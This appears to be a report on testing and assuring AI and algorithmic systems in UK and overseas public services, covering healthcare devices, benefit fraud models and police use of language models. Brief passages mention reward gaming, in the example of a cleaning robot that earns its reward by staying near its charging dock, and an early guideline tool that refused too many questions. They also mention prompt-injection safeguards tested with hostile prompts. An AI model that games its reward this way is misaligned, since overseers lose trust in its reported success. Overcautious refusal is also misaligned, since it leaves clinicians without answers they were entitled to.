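Approval still leaves gaps. For Class I devices, the lowest-risk group, nobody verifies the statement of intended purpose when they enter the market, according to experts quoted in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Products that do not count as devices are outside the regulator's remit. An approved body assesses a product, not the hospital that will use it, so it would have no reason to look at one hospital's portable X-ray machines.

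A model for predicting sepsis in the United States performed much worse in a hospital test than its developer had reported. Epic, which sells patient record systems, included the model in its software, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic had reported that the model ranked patients by risk with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and in 2021 reported an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). It raised an alert for 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those alerts were for someone who had sepsis. It identified only 183 cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics promptly.

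Epic replied that users need to tune the model to their hospital before relying on it, and that the researchers had not done so. If so, the published accuracy figures did not show how accurate the model would be when a hospital first switched it on. Epic later released a version that hospitals could train on their own patients' data.

A model can perform worse at a new site because the patients are older or sicker, the scanners produce different images, or staff record the same illness differently. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025, accepts that AI products may "perform differently in different settings", according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

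Many hospitals still don't run such tests. According to *Clinical Domain*, three-quarters of US health systems reported using at least one AI application by 2026, up from 59% a year earlier, and suppliers' accuracy figures often don't hold at the hospitals that buy their tools. *Clinical Domain* contrasts this with the Cleveland Clinic, which tested a different sepsis tool locally before expanding its use in 2025. Over more than 760,000 patient encounters, the tool identified 46% more cases than the clinic's older tools, with a tenth of the false alerts. These are the clinic's own results, and a comparison with older software doesn't show how many patients survived because of the new tool.

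### America's shared laboratories

Local testing is expensive, and a small hospital might see only ten patients with collapsed lungs a year, far too few to test an AI tool quickly. In December 2023 Nigam Shah and colleagues, including two federal officials, proposed sharing the work through a national network of "assurance laboratories", which would test health AI on data from many hospitals and publish the results. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals, universities and technology companies, set out to certify the laboratories.

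In 2024 Republican members of Congress objected to the plan because large companies in the coalition could end up judging their smaller competitors. The coalition then put more of its effort into documents, including a "model card" on which developers disclose how they built and tested a tool. In September 2025 it published guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. They recommended that hospitals monitor their AI tools, check them for bias and report safety problems confidentially, but compliance was voluntary. A national network on the scale Shah and colleagues had proposed did not yet exist.

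Hospitals would still have had some testing to do even if the network had succeeded. Shah also co-wrote a 2023 article arguing that hospitals should replace one-off tests on outside data with repeated tests on their own data. Such local testing is compatible with a central laboratory. A laboratory with images of 5,000 collapsed lungs from 50 hospitals could reject a poor tool and warn buyers about portable machines, so that each hospital needed only a short check of its own equipment. But if hospitals relied on the laboratory's certificate instead of doing that check, they would repeat the mistake they made with the sepsis alarm.

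### What the AI Airlock found

Language models make testing harder still, because they can produce almost any text. Since 2024 the MHRA has studied the problem in its AI Airlock, where companies and regulators try out ways of testing new devices. Four products completed the pilot and seven took part in the second phase, which ended in March 2026. The companies produced much of the evidence about their own products, so the results are more useful for learning how to test such devices than for judging how good they are.

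One pilot product, SmartGuideline, answers doctors' questions about treatment by looking up the relevant national guidelines and writing an answer based on them. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), doctors checked its answers to 436 questions and found no hallucinations (plausible but false statements). GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, produced 23 in the same number of answers. An earlier version of SmartGuideline was so cautious that it failed to answer 35 of 413 questions, while the later version failed to answer 5 of 436.

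The improvement is large, but zero in 436 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, by the rule of three. The risk scores, which multiply likelihood by severity, are less convincing. GPT-4o scored 9 and SmartGuideline scored 2. SmartGuideline's score was lower partly because the team rated the severity of its hallucinations as 1, since there had not been any. But a false statement about a drug dose is just as dangerous when it is rare. With the same severity rating for both products, SmartGuideline would have scored 6.

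TORTUS, a tool in the second phase, listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. About 39% of real-world notes showed signs of content outside the tool's intended purpose without active safeguards, compared with 20% with them. This matters legally as well as clinically, because a note-taking tool that suggests diagnoses may belong in a higher risk class. One safeguard, designed to block malicious instructions, reduced the problem in virtual tests but made no significant difference in live use, because real doctors were not trying to trick the software. Virtual tests alone would have overstated its benefit. Another safeguard, which removes invented content, worked in both settings.

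Most of the companies relied on a clinician to catch the remaining errors. The MHRA concluded that this control can weaken over time. TORTUS scored 0.989 for precision in live use, or roughly 11 errors per 1,000 items, and people who rarely find a mistake may stop looking for one. Participants suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each draft and how much they edit it. A more direct test would be to plant known errors in a few drafts, under supervision, and count how many the clinicians correct.

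The pilot found a possible example of over-reliance. A monitoring system called FAMOS tracked how often staff in Leeds and Glasgow agreed with AI readings of chest X-rays. Agreement rose over time in Glasgow but stayed about level in Leeds. The Glasgow readers were all trainees and often worked at night, while most of the Leeds readers were experienced and worked office hours. The MHRA treats fatigue and inexperience as likely causes. But each site had only four readers, so one person could account for much of the trend. Rising agreement might also mean that the trainees had learned when the AI was right.

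Updates raise a further problem, because approval covers only the version the regulator saw. NHS England tested one solution on a tool that summarises hospital stays for discharge letters. Its team listed in advance the changes it might make, such as new prompts or a new underlying model, and the tests each change would have to pass. The team cannot release a new version that invents more facts than the set limit allows. The tests cannot all be automatic. When Philips used one language model to grade another's summaries of X-ray reports in the pilot, the grader gave higher marks to summaries that included recommendations, even when radiologists considered those recommendations inappropriate.

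Changing how a tool is used can also be risky, even when the software stays the same. DeepX, which makes a tool for triaging possible skin cancers, explored reducing the number of results that clinicians confirm. Removing clinicians' confirmation would not change the model but could change the device's risk class. Draft UK regulations published in 2026 would let manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance, but only for devices that an approved body oversees.

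The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) published its recommendations in September. It recommended staged authorisation for new models, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to a learner driver's plates. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*, and plans to rely less on one-off approval and more on monitoring throughout a device's life. The third phase of the Airlock will focus on that monitoring. In August, Healthcare in Europe's *“From bricks to clicks”?* (2026) had reported a *BMJ Innovations* analysis which argued that the NHS lacks the safety arrangements its digital plans require.

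### What other public services can copy

A benefits agency or prison service could adopt several of these practices without waiting for a new law. It could keep a hazard log, require suppliers to list the controls they expect the organisation to carry out, and run each tool in the background on the organisation's own cases before anyone acts on the results. It would also have to cover risks to people's rights, because the NHS standards deal only with clinical harm.

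Other services also lack an agreed way to tell whether a tool was right. Doctors can usually find out whether a lung had collapsed, but officers and tribunals often disagree about whether someone is too disabled to work. Medicine has a milder form of this problem. In the second phase of the Airlock, a tool called Octopath detected 32% more dividing cells in tissue samples than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. Measuring only how often the tool agreed with pathologists would have underrated it.

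The clinical safety officer's authority would also be hard to reproduce. A doctor or nurse who approves software they know to be dangerous risks their registration, and with it their career. Lawyers answer to professional regulators similarly, but the data scientists and managers who approve a benefits tool generally do not. A department could give one official written power to stop a launch, but an official whose promotion depends on the department will find that power harder to use.

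Reporting is the easiest of the three to start. Anyone, including a patient, can report a suspected problem with a medical device through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, and manufacturers have their own channel. No equivalent national scheme exists for reporting a wrong risk score or fraud flag. But the MHRA found that patients, staff and manufacturers underuse the medical device channels, and that people often discover problems such as over-reliance only after harm. One public body told the National Commission that monitoring should include missed cases and near misses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability post market surveillance innovation* (2026).

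A benefits agency would find it much harder to count missed cases. The imaginary hospital finds out about missed collapsed lungs because a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray. Nobody reviews most refused claims, so the agency would have to pay experienced officers to decide a random sample of them again.

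## How are systems that decide benefits and flag fraud assured?

Much of the software in a benefits office applies eligibility rules, for example by cutting a payment when someone's earnings rise. Other tools score claims for the risk of fraud or error, or decide which cases officers look at first. A mistake in any of these systems can mean that someone is told to repay money they do not owe, or that their payments are delayed by an investigation. People on benefits can rarely afford a lawyer, and many no longer have the payslips or bank statements that would clear them.

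The best-known failures, in Australia and the Netherlands, involved fairly simple software that mostly did what officials had designed it to do.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010. It relied on income averaging. The government took the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what people had told the benefits office. But the law based each payment on what the person had earned in that fortnight.

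Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year (13 fortnights), then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. In this invented example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100. She earns nothing while claiming, so she is correctly paid A$500 a fortnight. But averaging her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights gives an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce her benefit to A$50. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850, when she owes nothing.

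The department asked people to explain the difference and used the average if they could not. In effect, the government left people to disprove debts it had not established.

Lawyers had warned against averaging before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy, while the Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme. In November 2014, Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission later found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes how the Social Services legal team sought advice to justify averaging in 2017, when people were openly questioning whether the scheme was lawful.

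The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019. By the Federal Court's later count, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In July 2023 the Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in his *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Holmes described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

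The main flaw was legal, and the software would have passed a test of whether it averaged incomes correctly. An assurance case would have had to claim that the law allowed the department to raise a debt from an average, and the 2014 advice would have rebutted that claim. Recalculating a few hundred old cases from real payslips would also have helped, by showing how often averaging produced a debt that the person did not owe.

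Appeals helped some people but did not stop Robodebt. A tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the department could accept a loss in one case and keep averaging everyone else's income. In an assurance case, each ruling would have been a defeater (a reason to doubt the case's claims), and someone would have had to answer it.

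### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 Dutch households receive help with childcare costs, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the national data protection authority. From 2013 the tax authority used a "risk classification model" to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model learned from past cases, and officials checked the applications with the highest scores. Its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

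The data protection authority found three separate breaches, according to BTW Media. The tax authority had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, had used nationality in the risk model, and had selected people by nationality when it looked for fraud. It should have deleted the records in 2014, but still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, as NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported. In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million.

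The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

Families were harmed further after selection, when the tax authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake. A family that had received €12,000 and could not prove that it had paid €300 of its own share could owe the full €12,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the head of the data protection authority later called those rulings "of an unprecedented seriousness". The government resigned in January 2021 over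 the scandal, in which tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a second parliamentary inquiry warned that year that the same thing could happen again.

Using nationality was a legal flaw that anyone could have found by reading the model's list of inputs. According to Amnesty International research reported by DutchNews.nl (2021), the tax authority did not assess human rights risks before it used the model. An impact assessment would have made someone justify each input, and comparing selection rates by nationality would have confirmed the problem. But neither check would have caught the repayment rule, because it was not part of the model. To catch it, the assurance case would have needed a claim about the whole process, such as that nobody has to repay more than they were overpaid.

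### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Some authorities have used fraud models without checking them for bias. Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its own, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Amsterdam tried to avoid bias in its tool, Smart Check, which selected new social assistance applications for further investigation.

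The city adopted these safeguards before it used the tool on real applicants:

- **Limited inputs.** The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims. It did not use sex, age, nationality or postcode.
- **A readable model.** The score was a sum of separate contributions, so staff could see which facts had raised it.
- **A human check.** An employee investigated each flagged application before anyone decided it.
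- **Bias tests.** The city compared how often the model wrongly flagged people from different groups.
- **Openness.** The City of Amsterdam described the tool in a public register and promised to decide after a pilot whether it was better for residents.
- **Consultation.** Officials asked outside experts and the Participation Council, a clients' council that includes people on benefits, for their views.

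The city had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The bias tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. Leaving out nationality had not prevented this, because other facts about a person can be correlated with it.

The city responded by reweighting the training data. A common method is to count some past cases more than others. Suppose investigators had found problems in 60 of 100 files on migrants (60%) and 120 of 300 files on other people (40%), or 45% of all files. Each migrant's file with a problem then counts as 0.75 of a file, and each one without a problem counts as 1.375. The weighted totals are 45 files with problems and 55 without, so the migrants' rate falls to 45%. Similar weights raise the other group's rate from 40% to 45%. The model can then no longer learn from the overall rates that migrants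 are riskier. In tests after reweighting, Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often.

In spring 2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months. The bias returned in a different form, with the model now wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The groups were small, so chance may explain part of the change. Smart Check also failed to achieve the city's main goal of fewer, better-aimed investigations. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. The city ended the project in November 2023.

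The public knows this much because Amsterdam gave several versions of the model, and data on its results, to reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. The reporters credit the city with following emerging best practice and investing a vast amount of time and money.

### Did assurance work in Amsterdam?

Arguably, the assurance worked. The city tested the tool for bias, piloted it on a limited number of real cases, compared it with its own caseworkers and stopped when the results were poor. Few public bodies have abandoned an AI system because of their own evidence. The pilot was essential because laboratory tests had suggested that reweighting had solved the bias problem.

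Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the clients' council's input on the tool's design and use as valuable, but council members had objected to the plan itself. They feared discrimination and asked why the city should score every applicant when few commit fraud. A lower error rate would not have answered that question. Their objections support a harsher reading, in which years of careful work on how to build the system could not make it acceptable because the city had spent too little time considering whether to build it.

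Both readings are partly right. The tests protected future applicants from a poor tool, but the council had objected before the pilot, when stopping would have been cheaper and no real applicant had been scored. A city that asks for such advice should have to answer it in writing before starting a pilot. The objection also applies beyond Amsterdam. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

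After the tool was stopped, caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate. They can be biased too, so the city should test their choices in the same way.

### The UK's model for benefit advances

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, has kept its fraud model running despite finding disparities. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Since May 2022 the model, which uses machine learning, has scored these requests. If a score is above a threshold, DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker reviews the request.

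The caseworker does not see the score or know whether the model selected the case, and some of the cases come from a control group. This is a better safeguard than a human check alone because the caseworker cannot defer to the score.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), its latest published fairness assessment, covers the year to March 2025. It compares how often the model refers people in each group with how often those referrals are correct. A referral counts as correct if the caseworker refuses the advance. A figure of 2 in the table means twice the comparison group's rate.

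| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

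DWP publishes only these ratios, not the rates behind them. Suppose the model refers 20 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 35–44, and 6 of the 20 are fraudulent. It would then refer 56 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 55–65, about 10 of them fraudulent. So about 46 honest people in the older group would have to prove their case, compared with 14 in the younger one. With the same starting figures for UK nationals, about 32 honest non-UK nationals in every 1,000 would face a review, compared with 14 UK nationals.

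DWP accepted that the results for older people and non-UK nationals needed attention and decided to retrain the model. It still concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model in the meantime.

DWP's fairness test is also too weak. It treats a result as good when both figures are above 1 or both are below 1, so the result for couples passes. But referrals of couples are only about a quarter as likely to be correct as referrals of single people. On the same starting figures, the model would find five times as much fraud among single claimants as among couples, yet send about the same number of honest people from each group for review. A better test would set a minimum share of correct referrals for every group.

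### What the auditors said

The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that DWP could test only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law, age. DWP analyses a characteristic only if it has data on at least 70% of the people concerned, and too few of the people the model referred had answered DWP's optional equality questions. The assessment therefore doesn't cover race or sex. An earlier analysis, from February 2024, had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP now says that its data on couples and illness cannot be used as a substitute for the legal categories of marriage and disability.

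DWP found that a referral typically delays an honest claimant's advance by one day. The auditors add that claimants have to find and send extra evidence, and that this burden falls disproportionately on the groups the model refers too often. The Public Law Project, a legal charity that gave evidence to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, reports that the committee concluded DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning".

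The model's savings are modest. DWP estimates them at £4.4 million over three years, or about £1.5 million a year, while it paid out £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25. It has no estimate of what the model cost. In December 2025 Schofield, the department's most senior official, said that about 7,000 requests had been refused (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025). He argues that the department's controls as a whole have prevented far more fraud. That may be true, but DWP does not check a random sample of advances to measure fraud, and its estimate of the loss for 2024–25 runs from zero to £60 million.

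DWP also says the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. It does not give the underlying rates, which could be 29% and 10%, or 2.9% and 1%. DWP describes the sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, the model could be at most twice as effective as the sample, not 2.9 times, even if the low-risk half contained no fraud. DWP may mean that it drew the same fraction of each group, but its wording is unclear.

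Outside scrutiny has not settled the matter. In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the watchdog saw classified information showing that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That rules out the Dutch fault, but not Amsterdam's, where bias appeared without nationality as an input. The IMA also concluded that EU citizens face no greater risk of disadvantage. This is hard to reconcile with a referral rate for non-UK nationals 2.27 times that of UK nationals, unless EU citizens are referred much less often than other non-UK nationals.

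### From advances to ongoing claims

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and how the results differed between protected groups. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the minister's reply, which gave no rates and said that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The reply relies on distinguishing an investigation from a review, much as the benefits triage tool's tier depended on whether sorting claims counts as deciding them.

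In November 2026 DWP was testing an AI model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department already selects claims with simple rules, and completed 924,000 reviews in 2024–25. Claimants have two weeks to send evidence and risk temporarily losing their payments if they miss the deadline. About 20% of the reviews found an error, so about 740,000 people with correct claims went through a review.

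It is unclear how well even the simple rules work. A random sample for the national fraud statistics found errors in 24% of claims, more than the targeted reviews did. DWP replies that the sample counts errors as small as 10p, while the reviews look for larger ones. According to its own equality analysis, targeting finds about 12 percentage points more error. Before replacing the rules with an AI model, DWP should show that the model finds errors better than both the rules and random selection, using the same definition of an error for all three.

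### What a benefits assurance case needs

A model could pass every accuracy and bias test and still repeat the worst parts of Robodebt or the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. So the assurance case needs at least four claims that such tests cannot support.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The law allows the agency to act on the tool's output in this way | A written opinion from lawyers outside the project, and a record of every later ruling |
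| The tool is better than current practice | A trial against officers' own choices and random selection |
| People know what the agency doubts and how to answer | A test in which claimants read the letter and explain what they would do next |
| The agency corrects wrong decisions, including those nobody appeals | Fresh decisions on a random sample of cases |

Legal authority has to be a separate claim, because accuracy can't make up for its absence. The lawyers who assess it also need to be independent. Holmes found that the in-house legal teams behind Robodebt were "compromised", so a project plan saying that lawyers had approved the scheme would have been poor evidence. Someone also has to keep the claim up to date. If a tribunal rejects the method, the agency should either appeal or stop using it in all cases.

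**A human baseline** is necessary because officials make mistakes too. Errors by DWP and other public bodies led to £1.1 billion of overpayments and £1.2 billion of underpayments in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026) reported that the department also cancelled almost 200 fraud penalties because of procedural errors and insufficient evidence. Defenders of fraud models can fairly say that critics compare the models with a perfect officer, but an agency that makes this argument has to measure how well its real officers perform, as Amsterdam did.

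**Notice** conflicts with secrecy. Officials told the National Audit Office that openness about fraud controls can help fraudsters get round them. This justifies keeping thresholds and weights private, but not sending people vague letters. An agency can tell a claimant that her stated rent differs from her landlord's figure without revealing how much that difference added to a score. The student in the Robodebt example could not have told what was wrong with the debt without knowing that the department had averaged her income.

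People may have a right to appeal that they cannot easily use, so a low appeal rate is weak evidence that decisions are correct. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 debt notices, 400 people appeal and 200 of them win. Appeals have then shown 2% of the notices to be wrong. The agency asks independent officers to decide 500 of the other 9,600 cases afresh, and they find that 75 of the debts (15%) were wrong. If that rate holds for all 9,600, another 1,440 people are paying money they do not owe, and appeals have corrected only about one wrong debt in eight. The agency could make appealing easier by pausing collection while an appeal is open, accepting bank statements when old payslips have gone, and paying for independent advice. Repeating the sample a year later would show whether more of the wrong debts were being corrected.

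## How can a general-purpose model be assured when it and its uses keep changing?

A fraud model does one task, so an agency can decide in advance what counts as a mistake and measure how often the model makes one. A general-purpose model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, has no set task, so an official can use the same assistant to shorten a witness interview and to draft a letter about housing benefit.

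The outputs are also open-ended, unlike those of a face search, which either returns the right person or does not. A two-page summary can omit a fact, invent one or stress the wrong point, and two competent people would write different good summaries. A model has no single error rate, because how often it goes wrong depends on the task, the document and the wording of the request.

The supplier usually runs the model on its own computers, and can replace the model or change the filters and standing instructions around it. After such a change, last month's test results are for a different product. Staff also keep finding uses that nobody has assessed.

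### What public bodies use language models for

Probation officers in England and Wales have used a Ministry of Justice tool called Justice Transcribe to turn conversations into notes. The government has also tested a chatbot that answers the public's questions using official web pages. Some American police departments use AI to draft reports from body-camera audio, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). AI agents also take actions, such as changing a record or sending an email.

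| Use | A mistake that could do harm |
|---|---|
| Transcription | The transcript drops the word "not" from a suspect's answer |
| Translation | "I pushed him" becomes "I hit him" |
| Summaries of evidence | The summary leaves out a witness who supports the alibi |
| Report drafting | The draft describes something the officer did not see |
| Advice to citizens | The answer gives the wrong deadline for an appeal |
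| Agents | The agent closes a claim that it should have paused |

AI software drafting a police report in Utah picked up a Disney film playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Someone noticed that error in time, but a missing "not" is much easier to overlook.

### The Derbyshire investigations

In May 2025, Derbyshire Constabulary approved its officers' use of Copilot for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, but barred them from entering operational, sensitive or personal data.

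In June 2026 the force announced a criminal investigation into an allegation of perverting the course of justice. Its statement, quoted in Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026), said an officer had allegedly used AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". The force took the officer off frontline duties and had made no arrests by then. According to unnamed sources in Irish Legal News' *England*, the detective used a chatbot to prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors. The article also reports a review of several rape convictions.

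The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which handles the most serious complaints against police, opened a misconduct inquiry in August. TechSpot, citing the BBC, reports that the inquiry concerns a senior Derbyshire detective. The detective allegedly used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations, and entered sensitive case information. The inquiry has made no finding, and the published accounts do not make clear whether both investigations concern the same officer. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reports that forces across England and Wales were told later that month to pause some uses of generative AI, including the preparation of court statements.

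If the allegations are true, more thorough testing of Copilot would not have prevented the misuse. The force had rules about tasks and data, but having rules doesn't show that staff follow them. A force could check by logging requests and reading a random sample. If 2% of requests break the rules, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.98^100). This check would take staff time, which forces are short of. Bisknell (2026) reports in *Derbyshire Policing boss warns of the “global threat” from AI* that, according to the county's policing boss, the cash-strapped force had no choice but to use AI to meet demand.

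### The cross-government testing framework

The Cross Government Testing Community, a network of test specialists, has written a shared guide for UK public bodies on testing AI. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, by the network's chair (Boban, 2025), separates three activities. Testing produces evidence about the whole system, including its data feeds and screens. Evaluation interprets that evidence and judges the model against agreed qualities, such as fairness and reliability. Assurance uses the results to give decision-makers justified confidence.

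| Stage | What the team does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Identifies risks and sets performance targets | A risk register and the figures the system must reach |
| Data preparation | Looks for gaps, errors and imbalance | Data quality measures and a record of where the data came from |
| Model development | Tries the model on data held back from training | Accuracy, gaps between groups, signs of memorising |
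| Validation and verification | Tests the system in realistic and hostile conditions, and lets users try it | Results for each quality, a list of defects, a recommendation |
| Operational readiness | Tries out the manual override, the fallback and the off switch | The time it takes to shut the system down |
| Deployment | Runs the full process in the live service | Final checks and a record of who approved the launch |
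| Monitoring | Watches for changes in data and results, and repeats tests | Incident reports and retest results |

When a department buys a language model, the supplier has already done most of the data and development work, so the department relies heavily on validation and monitoring.

The tests come in nine modules, covering input data, basic functions, bias, explanations, resistance to attack, speed, links with other systems, acceptance by users and ethics reviewers, and monitoring. Teams adapt them to the technology. For a language model, they add hostile prompts and have people judge whether answers are correct. For an agent, they check that staff can stop it and that it does not score well without doing its task. Boban gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns its reward by staying near its charging dock.

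How much testing a system needs depends on its risk. At the start, the team considers the effect on legal rights and safety, the number of people involved and how new the technology is. A tool that helps determine someone's legal position needs exhaustive testing and possibly an outside audit, while a spelling assistant needs only light testing. But departments set their own pass marks, so two could hold the same product to very different standards.

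For a major system, the tests usually end in a formal report that recommends going ahead, going ahead with conditions, or doing more work. Senior officials then decide. If the team cannot fix an ethical or safety problem, they have to accept it explicitly, which at least makes clear who is responsible for the decision.

### The Ministry of Justice's engineering rules

Boban describes the cross-government framework as a living tool that departments can adapt. The Ministry of Justice's *Engineering AI Governance Framework*, last reviewed in December 2025, makes its testing guidelines compulsory for the ministry's AI systems.

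Teams must present any new AI system, model or tool to the Technical Design Authority for approval before launch. Each project names an owner who is accountable for the system's performance, a technical lead, and a risk officer who decides how much human oversight it needs. The required tests cover accuracy, fairness and unusual cases, and include deliberate attacks if someone might manipulate the system. For critical uses, an expert also reads a sample of the outputs. Audits take place quarterly or yearly, depending on risk, and involve people outside the project where possible.

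The ministry's launch rule is stricter than the cross-government framework's. The ministry will not clear a system until it has passed every required test and the team has fixed every issue found. No language model could meet this rule if it were applied literally, because a persistent tester can always find another request that produces a bad answer. The rule could even discourage teams from looking for issues. A workable version would set a limit for each kind of error before testing begins.

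The rules for ready-made tools leave more responsibility to individual users. Copilot Chat is available to all the ministry's staff, who must check its outputs and follow official guidance. The authority can review the product once, but not every task that thousands of people use it for.

### A worked example: summaries of case files

Suppose a prosecution service wants a language model to summarise police files for the prosecutors who decide whether to charge. Police officers currently write these summaries. The numbers in this example are invented.

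The team defines an omission as material if the summary leaves out a fact, or mentions it so vaguely that a reader would miss it, and that fact could reasonably change a decision about charge, bail or disclosure to the defence. For example, the colour of a getaway car is material if the only witness saw a red car and the suspect owns a blue one, but not if the suspect admits driving the getaway car.

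The team picks 400 closed cases at random. To look for weaknesses, it also collects 50 difficult files, with several suspects or interviews through an interpreter, but leaves them out of the error rate. Two experienced prosecutors read each file separately and list the material facts before they see any summary, so that fluent writing cannot influence the list. They then check the officer's summary and the tool's against the list, without knowing which is which.

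The table shows how often the two reviewers agreed about the tool's summaries.

| | B found an omission | B found none |
|---|---|---|
| **A found an omission** | 24 | 14 |
| **A found none** | 10 | 352 |

They agreed on 376 of 400, or 94%. Much of that could be luck, because most summaries were fine. A found omissions in 9.5% and B in 8.5%, so two people marking at random at those rates would agree 83.6% of the time (0.095 × 0.085 + 0.905 × 0.915). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, shows how much of the remaining distance they covered:

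(0.94 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836) = 0.63

The team had required agreement between reviewers of at least 0.6. If it had been lower, the team would have had to rewrite the definition of an error and start again, because an error rate is of little use if reviewers cannot agree on what counts as an error.

A third prosecutor settles the disputed cases. In the final count, 32 of the tool's summaries (8%) and 36 of the officers' (9%) have a material omission. Both summaries have one in 12 cases, only the tool's in 20 and only the officer's in 24.

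Before the test, the team set two limits for release, and the tool had to meet both even at the unfavourable end of the margin of error. Its omission rate had to be no more than 3 percentage points above the officers' rate, and the share of its summaries that left out a material fact helpful to the suspect had to be below 5%.

The tool meets the overall limit on omissions. Its rate is 1 percentage point lower than the officers', though at worst the true rate could be about 2 points higher than theirs. But 22 of its 32 faulty summaries left out something that helped the suspect, compared with 10 of the officers' 36. Those 22 are 5.5% of all the tool's summaries, and the true rate could be as high as 8%, so the tool fails.

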